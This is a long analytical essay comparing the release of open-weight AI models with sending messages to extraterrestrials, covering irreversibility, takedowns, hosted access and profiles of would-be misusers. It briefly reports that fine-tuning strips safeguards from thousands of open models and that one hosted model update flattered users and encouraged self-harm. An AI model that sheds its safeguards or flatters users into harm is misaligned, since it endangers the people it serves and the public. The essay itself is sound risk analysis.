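# Releasing frontier model weights and messaging extraterrestrials: which precautionary arguments carry over

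## What are the two acts, and why compare them?

Messaging extraterrestrial intelligence (METI) means deliberately sending signals to possible civilizations elsewhere, usually by radio and in the hope of a reply. Some astronomers call it active SETI. SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, involves only listening and looking. Open-weight release means publishing the numbers that make up a trained artificial intelligence (AI) model, so that anyone can download, run and change it.

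Releasing frontier model weights and messaging extraterrestrials belong to different fields and mostly involve different people. But in both cases, a single sender does something that is hard or impossible to undo, cannot vet the recipients, and may expose people who had no say to the consequences. Astronomers and their critics have argued about this combination for half a century with almost no evidence, so they have had to state their premises explicitly. Their arguments can therefore inform the newer debate about model weights, provided someone rechecks the premises.

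### The Arecibo message

On November 16, 1974, staff at the Arecibo Observatory in Puerto Rico celebrated an upgrade that gave their 1,000-foot-wide telescope a new aluminum surface and a powerful radio transmitter. The astronomer Frank Drake, director of the center that ran the observatory, invited more than 200 guests and closed the ceremony by sending a message to the stars. His daughter, the journalist Nadia Drake, describes the event in Scientific American's *The Arecibo Message, Earth’s First Interstellar Transmission, Turns 50*.

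The message was 1,679 binary digits long. The transmitter shifted between frequencies to mark the ones and zeros, sending ten digits a second for a little under three minutes. The length was a clue to the layout. Because 1,679 is the product of the primes 23 and 73, the digits can form only two rectangles, one of which gives a picture. The picture shows a way of writing numbers, the chemical elements and molecules in DNA, a human figure, the size of the human population in 1974, the solar system (with Earth moved out of line to mark it as home) and the telescope.

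Drake aimed at Messier 13, a cluster of about 300,000 stars roughly 25,000 light years away. He chose it mainly because it would be overhead during the party, and the Arecibo dish, which sat in a sinkhole, could not steer freely. By the time the signal arrives, most of the cluster's stars will have drifted out of the beam, and a reply would take another 25,000 years. *A Protocol for Messaging to Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2011) treats the message as more a display of human technology than a real attempt at conversation, which seems fair.

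Martin Ryle, a British radio astronomer and Nobel laureate, was alarmed all the same. He wrote to Drake that it was "very hazardous to reveal our existence and location to the Galaxy", because any creatures out there might be "malevolent - or hungry". The astronomer Alan Penny's *The SETI Episode in the 1967 Discovery of Pulsars* (2013), the fullest account of the episode, traces the worry to late 1967, seven years before Arecibo, when Ryle's group at Cambridge picked up radio pulses so regular that they looked artificial. The pulses came from pulsars, which are spinning neutron stars, but for a few weeks nobody could be sure. Ryle's colleague Antony Hewish later remembered him saying, half joking, that they should burn the records, because people would want to reply and an invasion might follow. Jocelyn Bell Burnell, who first spotted the pulses, does not remember any talk of secrecy.

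Many retellings add that Ryle asked the International Astronomical Union, the profession's world body, to condemn such transmissions. Penny reports that neither Ryle's archive nor the union's contains a letter making that request. Another British radio astronomer, Sir Bernard Lovell, did write a private letter in 1976, apparently at the prompting of Ryle and several others, asking whether the union should bring the matter to the attention of governments. The union consulted Drake and decided to do nothing.

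Ryle put his case more carefully in a 1977 letter to a member of the public, in which he called it wrong for "one group of scientists in one country" to plan powerful transmissions without a proper international discussion. This is a better objection than the warning about hungry aliens because it doesn't depend on any opinion about aliens.

Sullivan (1979), in *What If We Succeed?*, suggested that Ryle's alarm was a reaction to somewhat distorted news, and that he may not have realized how distant the target was or how faint the signal would be on arrival. Drake's reply to Ryle, quoted in the online encyclopedia daviddarling.info, was blunter: "It's too late to worry about giving ourselves away. The deed is done." He meant that television, military radar and spacecraft commands had been leaking into space for years.

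### Later messages, and who took which side

The Russian radio engineer Alexander Zaitsev led the next big transmissions, from a planetary radar at Evpatoria in Crimea. His paper *Messaging to Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence* lists three projects: Cosmic Call 1 in 1999, the Teen Age Message in 2001 and Cosmic Call 2 in 2003. All went to Sun-like stars about 33 to 70 light years away, and they lasted hours, compared with minutes for Arecibo's. The Teen Age Message included melodies on the theremin, an electronic instrument whose nearly pure tones are easy to pick out over long distances.

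In October 2017, METI International and a Barcelona music festival sent music and a short course in mathematics and science to Luyten's Star, using a transmitter near Tromsø in Norway. The psychologist Douglas Vakoch, who founded METI International after leaving the SETI Institute, describes the project in Scientific American's *New Keys to Help Extraterrestrials Unlock Our Messages*. The star is 12.4 light years away, so a prompt reply could arrive in the early 2040s. Nadia Drake counts at least two dozen deliberate messages since Arecibo, including a Beatles song and an advertisement for Doritos. The anthropologist Kathryn Denning told her that there are probably others nobody has heard about.

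Zaitsev and Vakoch are the main advocates of sending messages. Zaitsev argues mainly that no search can ever succeed if every civilization only listens. Vakoch shares this worry, and said in an interview, Science Focus' *Dr Douglas Vakoch on sending messages into space for aliens*, that the galaxy may be full of civilizations that listen well but never transmit. He has also argued that because light-speed delays make every exchange precious, the older, more experienced civilization should do the hard work of deciphering, so humanity, as the younger one, should send first. David Brin, a scientist and science fiction writer who opposes unilateral sending, replied in Cato Unbound's *Trust Me, I Know Exactly What’s Out There!* (2014). He congratulated Vakoch on what might be the first cogent argument for METI, but concluded that it fails.

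The critics differ widely in tone. The physicist Stephen Hawking compared a visit from aliens to the arrival of Columbus in America, "which didn't turn out well for the Native Americans". John Gertz, the harshest of them, called METI "unwise, unscientific, potentially catastrophic, and unethical". Both remarks appear in *Visions of Human Futures in Space and SETI* (Wright and Oman-Reagan, 2017), a review of the debate by an astronomer and an anthropologist. Billingham and Benford are calmer in *Costs and Difficulties of Large-Scale 'Messaging'* (2011). They ask for a moratorium on new transmissions until international meetings have reached a consensus, and are happy to keep listening in the meantime. John Billingham worked at the SETI Institute, so this is in large part a dispute within the field, among people who all want to find extraterrestrial intelligence.

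James Benford urged caution about sending the signal to Luyten's Star, but he also doubted that it was detectable at interstellar distances at all. *Reworking the SETI Paradox* (Cortellesi, 2020), a defense of METI, sets out both claims among the opponents' arguments. Although a signal nobody can detect seems harmless, the claims are compatible if the worry is mainly about future transmitters much stronger than today's, and Billingham and Benford do write about future efforts "of great magnitude and cost". The size of the danger therefore depends heavily on which transmission one has in mind, and the same will be true of AI models.

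Wright and Oman-Reagan suggest that a person's attitude to METI generally reflects their prior beliefs about how likely alien contact is to help or harm, and how likely a message is to change whether anyone notices us. Nobody has data on either. People who disagree about open-weight release also start from different beliefs, but they can at least look at what happened after earlier releases.

### What a developer releases

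A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, consists of a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program. The program turns text into numbers, combines them with the weights in a long series of steps, and produces a probability for every possible next fragment of text. During training, a computer makes predictions on huge quantities of text and adjusts the weights a little each time to improve the predictions, which takes enormous computing power. Whatever the model has learned is stored in the weights, and anyone who has the weights can copy them like any other file.

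*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) counts a model as open-weight only if the developer provides the complete weights, the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into fragments), a full account of the architecture and enough code to run the model on any input. People often call such models "open source", but that label is usually too generous. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that many "open" releases leave out the training data or the full code, so outsiders can use and alter the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch. These omissions matter less for questions of risk, because the weights are the part someone needs to repurpose the model.

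The alternative is hosted access, in which the model stays on its developer's servers and users send requests and get answers back. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) applies the term only to use through a particular application, such as a chatbot on a phone, and lists direct access by computer code as a separate level. A broader sense that covers both is more useful for a comparison with METI, because the developer keeps the model either way. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that the developer can then watch for abuse, limit how fast people send requests, cut off a user, update the safeguards or shut the model down. The developer can do none of this to a copy of the weights that somebody has downloaded.

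Fine-tuning is further training that changes how an existing model behaves. It needs far less data and computing power than the original training, and most uses are harmless. A hospital might adapt a model to medical records, or a university might improve a model's performance in a language the developer neglected. The same technique can remove a model's refusals of dangerous requests, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) counts thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned to disable safeguards. Some companies also let customers fine-tune hosted models, but the training runs on the company's machines, so the company can inspect or refuse it.

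The hard cases are frontier models, meaning those at or near the highest general capability at the time. Most open-weight models are small or unremarkable, and nobody proposes to treat their release like a message to extraterrestrials.

### Seven arguments and one test

The two debates barely overlap. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) credits the philosopher Clément Vidal with one suggestion that connects them, which is to transmit an entire language model that recipients could question for years without waiting for each answer to cross space. That would be both METI and open-weight release, but Vidal's interest is in efficient communication, and the review does not compare the risks of the two. The comparison here is therefore an inference from two separate literatures, and neither side of the METI debate should get credit or blame for its conclusions.

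Critics of METI rely on four arguments, and its defenders rely on three replies. The table states each in one sentence, alongside what would have to be true for it to hold for releasing model weights.

| Argument | As people make it about METI | What has to be true of weights |
|---|---|---|
| The act cannot be undone | Nobody can call back a signal that has left Earth, so a mistake is permanent. | Copies remain usable whatever the developer does later. |
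| The recipients may be hostile | Nobody knows the recipients' motives, and some may have both the will and the power to harm us. | Some people who download the model want to do harm, and it helps them. |
| One sender binds everyone | Any group with a strong enough transmitter can expose the whole planet without its consent. | One developer's release puts people at risk who never agreed to it. |
| We should wait and consult | Senders should hold off until a broad international discussion has reached agreement. | Delay is possible, and discussion could change the decision. |
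| They already know of us | Ordinary radio and radar have given Earth away, so a message adds little danger. | People could get much the same help without the release. |
| Silence has costs | If everyone listens and nobody sends, everyone loses whatever contact would have brought. | Keeping the weights closed withholds benefits that hosted access cannot supply. |
| Waiting teaches nothing | No research can settle whether sending is safe, so waiting until we know could mean waiting forever. | Nobody can learn much about a model's dangers before releasing it. |

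*Policy options for the radio detectability of Earth* (2018) gives the last and least familiar of the seven replies. It treats the risk of METI as an undecidable problem and concludes that a moratorium cannot be based on a promise to learn first and act later.

An argument carries over only if its premises hold in the new case. Similar conclusions are not enough. Vakoch's argument about deciphering, for example, does not carry over. It depends on signals taking years to travel between the parties and on one party being far older than the other. Neither condition holds for a developer publishing weights, so the argument gives no reason to publish, even if it is a good reason to signal Luyten's Star.

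The test can also show that an argument is stronger for AI. Hawking had to guess whether hostile aliens exist, but we know that hostile people do, so a premise that is speculative in astronomy may be a fact for AI. Some premises will hold only in part, or only for some models, and the argument will then be correspondingly weaker. When an argument fails, that removes only one reason for its conclusion. A release might still be reckless, or harmless, for reasons that don't apply to messaging extraterrestrials.

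## Can either act be undone?

No message sent to extraterrestrials since Arecibo can be recalled, because radio signals travel at the speed of light and nothing can overtake them. A sender who regrets a message can only transmit another, which will trail the first by the time between the two transmissions. The second signal would also help a recipient confirm where the first came from.

The signal does weaken with distance, though, because its power spreads over an ever larger sphere. Its strength at distance R is W / (4πR²), where W is the transmitter's power multiplied by how tightly the antenna focuses it, so doubling the distance cuts the strength to a quarter. Billingham and Benford did this calculation for Cosmic Call 1, the 1999 message from Evpatoria. At 70 light years its strength falls to about 2 × 10⁻²⁵ watts per square meter. A civilization with a dish like the one that sent it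 could read the content from no more than 3 light years away, and no star except the Sun is that close. With the Square Kilometre Array, a far larger telescope then being planned, the limit rises to 19 light years, which is still short of every star on the target list.

If listeners added up what they received over four hours, they could detect a message as a burst of energy from 108 light years away with a dish like Evpatoria's, or from 648 with the larger array, but they couldn't recover any of the content. That would disappoint a sender who wants a conversation, and the message could still give away our location, as Martin Ryle feared. The signal also has no maximum range. A receiver with four times the collecting area can detect it from twice as far, so its reach depends on the listeners' equipment, which nobody on Earth knows anything about.

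*Phoning E.T.* (Wall, 2017) reports that a team sent a message to Luyten's Star from October 16 to 18, 2017. It should arrive in early 2030. In December 2026 it still has more than three years to travel, but no one could stop it, even if everyone involved regretted sending it.

The Arecibo message has travelled about 52 of the 25,000 light years to its target star cluster. Frank Drake rejected the common claim that the cluster will have drifted out of the beam by the time the message arrives. According to National Geographic, he expected the cluster to move by only a fraction of the beam's width.

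These delays give some protection. No response to the Luyten's Star message can reach Earth before the 2040s unless it travels faster than light. By contrast, people can start using a published AI model the day it is released.

### One pulse or a long program

A signal that can't be recalled matters only if someone receives it, and the recipients would have to be looking at the right patch of sky, on the right frequency, as it passes. *The Benefits and Harms of Transmitting Into Space* (Haqq-Misra, Busch and colleagues, 2013) concludes that all the attempts so far were too brief to have much chance of being detected, and that effective METI would mean transmitting for at least hundreds or thousands of years. Lone Signal, a company with its own METI project, paid for that study, which might be a reason for suspicion, but METI's critics Billingham and Benford also call the messages to date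 "very unlikely to be detected, even by very nearby stars".

Repetition also makes a message more credible to its recipients. Astronomers distrust a signal that appears only once because detectors produce false alarms, so *A Protocol for Messaging to Extraterrestrial Intelligence* recommends regular repeats. Vakoch told Wall that the Luyten's Star message was a prototype for something people would probably have to do "100 times, or 1,000 times, or 1 million times".

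The time and cost rise quickly with the number of stars targeted. *Searching for Cost Optimized Interstellar Beacons* (2008) cites the astronomer Seth Shostak's estimate that a beacon would have to cover about 100,000 stars to have a reasonable chance of finding a working receiver. Shostak wanted it to stay on each star for a week so that the recipients could check what they had found, but a single pass would then take 2,000 years. The paper argues for much shorter visits. The beacon could return to each star every ten years if it spent an hour on each, or every day if it spent a second.

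Sending a signal farther also takes more power. *Messaging with Cost Optimized Interstellar Beacons* (2008) puts the effective power needed to reach beyond 1,000 light years at more than 10¹⁷ watts, roughly ten thousand times Arecibo's. Billingham and Benford estimate that a beacon with that range would cost $1.2 billion if it sent short pulses and $6.8 billion if it ran continuously.

A METI program with a real chance of success would therefore be a large installation that its operators could shut down. Radio and laser transmissions would also end if maintenance stopped, as *Transmitting signals over interstellar distances* (2013) notes. But the same paper also considers placing objects in orbits where they would regularly dim the Sun as seen from elsewhere. Some of those orbits could last 100,000 to a million years without maintenance.

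This greatly weakens the irreversibility argument against METI. Nobody can recall the transmissions already sent, but probably nobody will hear them. The kind that somebody might hear would leave decades or centuries to change course.

The argument still has some force, because ending a program does not stop the pulses already sent, and any one of them could be detected. Operators would also have little information for deciding whether to stop. Haqq-Misra and colleagues estimate that even a program limited to stars within 50 light years would have to transmit for at least 100 years before communication could occur. For much of that time, the operators could stop transmitting but would have heard nothing from the recipients to help them decide.

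### Why one upload is enough

Computers can copy a file of weights exactly, so the hundredth copy works as well as the first. Users can verify a copy with a checksum, a short code computed from the file that will almost certainly differ if even one digit has changed. Anyone with a copy can pass it on from anywhere, even years later. A developer therefore needs to upload the weights only once, whereas a METI sender has to keep transmitting to have much hope of being heard.

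For METI, then, the act that cannot be undone is probably futile, while the one that would be effective can be stopped. Publishing weights is effective and cannot be undone. This suggests, though it is again an inference, that the first argument against METI is much stronger when applied to open-weight release than to radio messages.

Meta meant to limit access to its language model LLaMA, but the model leaked in 2023. On February 24, Meta offered it to researchers at universities, government agencies and nongovernmental organizations, who had to request access and accept a noncommercial license. About a week later, someone posted a link to the entire package on the forum 4chan. *Runaway LLaMA* reports that users promptly put the model on GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where people share code and models, and that Meta responded with takedown requests. CyberScoop reported that one user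 asked Meta to add the download link to its own research page on GitHub.

The link used BitTorrent, which lets people download pieces of a file from one another's computers, so there is no central copy to delete. Someone who wants the file needs only a magnet link, a short piece of text. As 404 Media explained when the French company Mistral released a model this way, the file stays available as long as one person is still sharing it.

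A takedown notice from Meta (2023), dated March 20, named one GitHub repository (a shared project folder). GitHub applied the notice to that repository and all its copies, 403 in total, but this did not affect the torrents. In June, two US senators complained to Meta that the model had become "available to anyone, anywhere in the world, without monitoring or oversight", according to *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn of Misuse* (2023), from Senator Josh Hawley's office. LLaMA is weak by the standards of 2026, but an exact copy of a much stronger model would spread in the same way.

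### What a takedown reaches

In one respect, a release is slightly easier to contain than a signal. A developer who regrets a release can withdraw the license, ask hosting sites to remove the model, or put pressure on the companies that rent out computers. A METI sender has no equivalent options, because no intermediary handles the signal on its way to a target such as Luyten's Star.

Removal by hosting sites works best against casual users, who give up if the model isn't in the obvious place. It doesn't affect existing copies, and removing a model quickly doesn't help much. In April 2024, Microsoft researchers released WizardLM 2 and deleted it a few hours later because they had skipped a required test for toxic output. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* reports that several people had already downloaded the model and uploaded it again.

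Removal also depends on the sites being willing to do it. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, found that Hugging Face had taken down one model marketed for cyberattacks while many similar ones stayed up. Some people are trying to make removal pointless. Pirate Face, in *Turn AI into torrents that live forever*, advertises links to open models "that can never be taken down". That advertising overstates the case, because a torrent dies when the last person stops sharing it. This might happen to an obscure model, but probably not to a powerful one that people are afraid of losing.

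Withdrawing a model's license gives criminals no reason to stop using it, and often it doesn't bind law-abiding companies either. According to its page on Hugging Face, the largest version of WizardLM 2 came with the Apache 2.0 license, a standard open-source license that grants permission perpetually and irrevocably. Microsoft could take down its own files, but people who had already downloaded the model kept the right to use it. LLaMA's license was stricter, so Meta could still object on copyright grounds, but whoever leaked the model had already ignored the terms.

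Cloud providers are a more promising target, because the largest models need expensive chips that most people rent. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that policymakers should recognize how well placed the firms that provide access to models often are. Pressure on them could reach many ordinary businesses and some attackers. But providers also adopt new models quickly. The cloud company OctoAI had already put WizardLM 2 online for its customers by the time Microsoft withdrew it. Tech Policy Press notes that users can run open weights on their own computers as well as rented ones. Pressure on providers therefore misses anyone with enough hardware, as well as anyone who finds a provider in a country that doesn't cooperate.

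Together these measures can make a model much harder to get. They mostly stop people who obey rules or don't try very hard, which is still useful because many would-be misusers won't make much effort. But if a model is recalled because a few determined people could do great damage with it, those people are the most likely to keep their copies.

### Models that stay on the server

A developer that hosts its model can withdraw a version after releasing it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from the same company with more than three million downloads a month. If evaluators found a similar fault in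 that model, OpenAI could publish a corrected one, but it couldn't make people who had already downloaded the original switch.

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from two of Anthropic's hosted models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer in the world (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). They stayed down for 18 days (R Street Institute, *Model Panic*). The government then relaxed the controls, and Anthropic restored global access to Fable 5 (Fortune 2026). Anthropic could cut off access everywhere at once and later restore it because it hosted the models, whereas a developer that had released its model's weights could not have done either.

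Hosting doesn't make everything reversible. People keep the answers a model has already given them, and a thief or a careless recipient can make a closed model's weights public, as happened with LLaMA.

The power to withdraw a model is also a drawback for the people who rely on it. After the June shutdown, the defense contractor Palantir urged customers to use open-weight models so that they could "control their fate", as Lawfare reported. A hospital that builds its records system around a model may want a guarantee that nobody can switch the model off. Irreversibility is therefore part of the appeal of open weights, whereas a METI sender gains nothing from being unable to recall a signal.

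A developer can host a model first and publish its weights later, but it can't take the weights back once they are public. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai announced that its model GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. Selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments in the meantime. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) adds that Z.ai acknowledged it would have no control over how the model was used or modified once the weights were public. Z.ai published the weights on August 25, three days before its deadline, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*.

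### Do released models go stale?

Being unable to recall published weights remains a problem even though, as a defender of open release might point out, newer models soon overtake any model that is public today. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that independent measures put Kimi K3, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, within one generation of the US frontier, and few people expect it to stay there. A lower ranking won't change what the model can do for its user, because that depends on the weights, which stay the same. If a model can guide someone through a dangerous procedure today, every copy will be able to do so in ten years.

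*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes how OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b, before its release in August 2025, on the practical know-how and troubleshooting that matter for biological risks. The model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's frontier closed model, and the best models on the test, open and closed, came within five points of the estimated level of human experts. gpt-oss-120b has since fallen well behind the frontier, but it should still get about the same score on that test today.

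Whether a fixed ability stays dangerous depends partly on whether its target changes, and software does change. Axios reports that Z.ai credits its GLM models with finding more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them rated critical or high. Once programmers fix a flaw and users install the update, an old model's ability to exploit it is much less useful. Stokel-Walker describes a test in which Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 could write working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts, but such attacks mainly threaten people who haven't updated. The staleness argument therefore has some merit for cyberattacks, provided defenders use the newer models and people install the fixes.

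This argument is much weaker for biology, because people can't be patched like software, and vaccines and treatments take time. It fails completely where the model's output is itself the harm, because a better model elsewhere doesn't stop anyone from producing that output. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

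A newer open model may make an old one obsolete for attackers, but only by giving them something better. Old models can also become more useful. Fine-tuning can add abilities the developer never intended, and as chips get cheaper, a model that needed a rack of servers at release may eventually run on a desktop computer.

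## Who receives the transmission, and what can be known about them?

Nobody can take back a signal or a published model, but how much that matters depends on who receives it and what they do with it. In 2013, Haqq-Misra and colleagues split this question into separate quantities for METI. They couldn't estimate most of them, but the breakdown shows what is unknown, and much of it also applies to model weights.

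### What a message is worth

In simplified notation, the chance that anyone detects a signal is

D = (V / G) × N × F

V is the volume of space within which a good enough receiver could detect the signal, and G is the volume of the galaxy. N is the number of technological civilizations in the galaxy, and F is the fraction of them that keep telescopes able to pick up a signal of that strength. The formula assumes that civilizations lie evenly across the galaxy. They only have to notice the message, not understand it. A sender can change only V, for example by using a stronger transmitter. (Strictly, D is the expected number of civilizations that detect the signal, which is close to the probability only when it is small.)

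The next quantity is the expected response:

R = b × B − h × H

Here b is the probability that a civilization that has found us responds in a way that helps, and B is the size of the benefit; h is the probability of a harmful response, and H is the size of the harm. A response that makes no difference counts as zero.

R is very sensitive to the estimated chance of harm, as an example with invented numbers shows. If a helpful response has a 50% chance and a value of 10 units, while a harmful one has a 1% chance and a value of −1,000, then R is 5 − 10, or −5. If the chance of harm is 0.1%, R is 5 − 1, or +4. Contact is therefore worthwhile if the chance of alien hostility is 0.1% but not if it is 1%, and nobody can tell those two chances apart.

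The full value of sending a message is then

U = D × R × T + E − C

T, the longevity term, equals 1 if civilizations typically last long enough for a signal to travel between neighbors. It equals 0 if they don't, because one side will probably have died out before any reply arrives. This is crude, since a few civilizations might last far longer than average. E is the benefits that need no reply, such as public education, and C is the cost of the project.

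### From one civilization to ten thousand

Estimates of N usually come from the Drake equation, which Frank Drake, Carl Sagan and others developed at a 1961 meeting in Green Bank, West Virginia. It multiplies seven factors: the rate at which stars form, the fraction of stars with planets, the number of potentially habitable planets per system, the fractions of those planets on which life, then intelligence, then detectable technology arise, and the number of years a technological civilization lasts.

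Astronomers have reasonable figures for the early factors in the Drake equation, such as star formation and planets. The later factors, such as how often life and intelligence arise, rest on a single example, Earth. Even that example tells us less than it seems to, because anyone who asks how common intelligent life is must live on a planet where it arose, however rare such planets are.

Haqq-Misra and colleagues compare three estimates, all of which assume that civilizations last 10,000 years. The last column applies their longevity rule to each.

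| Estimate | Civilizations in the galaxy, including ours | Nearest neighbor | Could a reply arrive in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Rare Earth" | 1 | In another galaxy | No |
| Green Bank, 1961 | 10 | About 15,000 light years | No |
| Drake's later estimate | 10,000 | About 2,500 light years | Yes |

In the first two cases the response term disappears and the value of sending is E − C, which might be positive for a cheap transmission that gets schoolchildren interested in astronomy and negative for an expensive beacon. In the third case the response could matter far more than anything else, but its sign depends on whether the recipients would help or harm us. So the framework does not determine whether sending is good or bad on balance. Haqq-Misra and colleagues decline to guess and, like Wright and Oman-Reagan, attribute the disagreement largely to prior beliefs.

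### Would they be friendly?

Humans have had radio for only about a century. *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?* (Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman, 2011) argues that any civilization able to contact us is probably much older and far stronger than ours. We would almost certainly lose a fight, so the outcome of contact would depend mainly on what the extraterrestrials wanted.

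Sagan thought people worried too much about predatory aliens. When a New York Times editorial warned astronomers about them in December 1982, he replied in a letter that The Planetary Report (1983) reprinted. He conceded that nobody knows what extraterrestrials want, but he thought creatures that evolved separately were unlikely to find human protein tasty. If they did, he argued, they could make it at home for much less than the cost of the trip.

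In a paper from the same year, Sagan and the astronomer William Newman suggested that advanced civilizations would have outgrown aggression toward others. In *Xenology*, Brin mentions their related suggestion that truly advanced cultures would keep their populations from growing, which would remove one reason to take over others' planets.

The main argument for this optimism is that a species with weapons that can destroy it will eventually use them on itself unless it loses its aggressive habits, so the civilizations old enough to meet us should be peaceful. An essay in Cato Unbound points out that this is also convenient for people who expect life to be common, because they need to explain why nobody has heard from it. A bigger problem is that the argument rules out only species that destroy themselves. A species can live at peace with itself and still treat outsiders badly, much as humans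 treat cattle.

Despite his optimism, Sagan did not support METI. He thought that humanity was probably the youngest civilization with radio astronomy, so it should listen and let the older ones broadcast. Vakoch later argued from the same age difference that humanity should transmit.

The geographer Jared Diamond preferred to look at what humans have done on meeting unfamiliar people or apes. In a passage that Baum and colleagues quote, he warned that aliens might "kill, infect, dissect, conquer, displace or enslave us". He also called the Arecibo message "suicidal folly" and compared it to the behavior of Atahualpa, the last Inca emperor, who told his Spanish captors about the wealth of his capital and gave them guides to get there. Stephen Hawking drew a similar comparison with Columbus. According to Associated Press' *Stay home ET. Stephen Hawking* (2010), he expected most alien life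 to resemble microbes or small animals, but thought advanced species might be "nomads, looking to conquer and colonize".

These analogies work best if aliens would want something we have. The Spanish crossed an ocean for gold, but water and metals are abundant in space, as the astrobiologist Caleb Scharf notes in Nautilus' *We Better Think Twice About What We Say to ET* (2022). But he concedes that a habitable planet, or the products of billions of years of evolution, might be rare enough to be worth the journey.

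Lane, in *Self-Preservation and Information*, gives a reason for hostility that doesn't depend on greed. Whatever a civilization wants, it has to survive to get it, and the threats it would find hardest to manage come from other civilizations. Lane draws on the novelist Liu Cixin's idea of the "dark forest", in which every civilization hides and destroys any other it finds. Even a primitive neighbor is dangerous in this picture, because its technology might advance enormously before anyone could respond, or it might reveal the stronger civilization's location to one stronger still. But Lane also expects advanced civilizations to value information, and a planet like ours would be a rich source of it, so they would have reason to study us as well as to guard against us.

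Unselfish aliens might not be safe either. Baum and colleagues describe a civilization that values all civilizations equally, sees from Earth's changing atmospheric chemistry that we are expanding destructively, and attacks us to protect the others. But Baum and colleagues also suspect that civilizations that grow as fast as they can usually exhaust their resources and collapse, since otherwise we would probably have noticed one by now. If so, we would mostly meet restrained civilizations, although one that expanded at the fastest rate it could sustain would still be a serious threat.

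It may also be a mistake to assume that the members of an extraterrestrial society all want the same thing, which the astronomer Jason Wright calls the "monocultural fallacy". Scharf adds that whoever hears us could be a few specialists or obsessives with little influence in their own society. That society will have changed by the time the message arrives, in ways the sender cannot know.

Each of these arguments is coherent, and no observation favors one over the others. Humans are the only technological species anyone has studied, and they have been both generous and murderous to strangers.

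### The same formula for model weights

Haqq-Misra and colleagues wrote their formula for radio signals, so applying it to AI is an inference, but most of its terms have clear counterparts. Reception of a powerful model is certain, since anyone with an internet connection is in range. The longevity term is 1, because people can respond the same day. F becomes the fraction of people who have the skill and hardware to use the model.

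The response term needs a bigger change. With METI, the usual fear or hope concerns one response from one civilization, which will turn out well or badly. A released model gets an enormous number of responses at once, some good and some bad, and its value is the sum of them all. Every extra helpful user adds to the total benefit, but doesn't make a harmful user any less likely. (Only harm that people could not have done without the release belongs in the sum, which is a separate and difficult question.)

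The recipients of released weights are people, or software acting on their behalf. Criminologists, intelligence agencies and security companies have studied hostile recipients of this kind for decades, so a developer can at least begin to estimate their skills, motives and numbers.

Zhang's taxonomy organizes part of that knowledge by describing a potential misuser with six attributes: skill with AI, prior knowledge of the dangerous field, the organization they work within, existing equipment, money, and the time they are willing to spend. Equipment has four levels and every other attribute has five, so there are 12,500 possible profiles.

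Zhang works through two of them. One is a radicalized microbiology graduate student who works alone and has a shared university laboratory, under $1,000 and several months. The other is a gang of five criminals with rented infrastructure, moderate funds and good AI skills, who want a quick payoff but know little about their target. Both could be labeled "moderately capable", but they need different things from a model. The student already knows the biology and might want help with planning, while the gang needs the model to supply knowledge about its target. A developer that tested its model against only one of them could miss the danger from the other.

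Historical cases provide some of the levels. Zhang cites a study of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000 in 2026 dollars. The September 11, 2001 attacks cost about $900,000, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent roughly $69 million on its sarin nerve agent program. In a database of American terrorism cases, 98% of those with usable dates took no more than three years from the start of planning. These cases don't predict what the next attacker will do, but astronomers have no comparable evidence about aliens.

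The taxonomy covers only people's abilities, not their motives, and Zhang doesn't estimate how many people fit each profile. A developer would need to know both to work out the probability of harm.

Developers' own policies are often much vaguer. Zhang collected the descriptions of potential misusers in safety policies that 12 companies had published by April 2026. Magic, an AI startup, described an attacker as skilled as a talented computer science undergraduate, with three months and $1 million of computing. Others mentioned only "terrorists" or "low-skilled" actors, and three described nobody. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have mostly not published such descriptions, although they are the ones that can't withdraw a model if they have misjudged who will use it.

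Hardware limits who can use the largest models, much as the need for a telescope limits who can detect a signal. Zhang puts the price of an Nvidia H100, a high-end AI chip, at about $40,000. A dedicated cluster of such chips for fine-tuning costs $50,000 to $1 million, and large-scale malicious fine-tuning costs $1 million to $10 million.

Almost none of the European plotters could have afforded to buy that equipment. But renting is cheaper, and running a model takes much less equipment than retraining it. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, cites an estimate that the United States hosts 75% of the world's computing capacity, which leaves a quarter elsewhere for people who want to avoid American rules.

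### A million small risks

Even if almost every recipient is harmless, the small risks add up. Suppose each recipient has a one in a million chance of both intending serious harm and managing to cause it with the model's help. If a million recipients act independently, the chance that none of them causes such harm is 0.999999 to the power of one million, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one does is about 63%. That chance is about 10% with 100,000 recipients and about 95% with three million.

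The risk doesn't have to be the same for every recipient. If 100 recipients each have a 1% chance and all the others have none, the overall risk is still about 63%. This case would be much easier for the police, because they would have only a hundred people to find.

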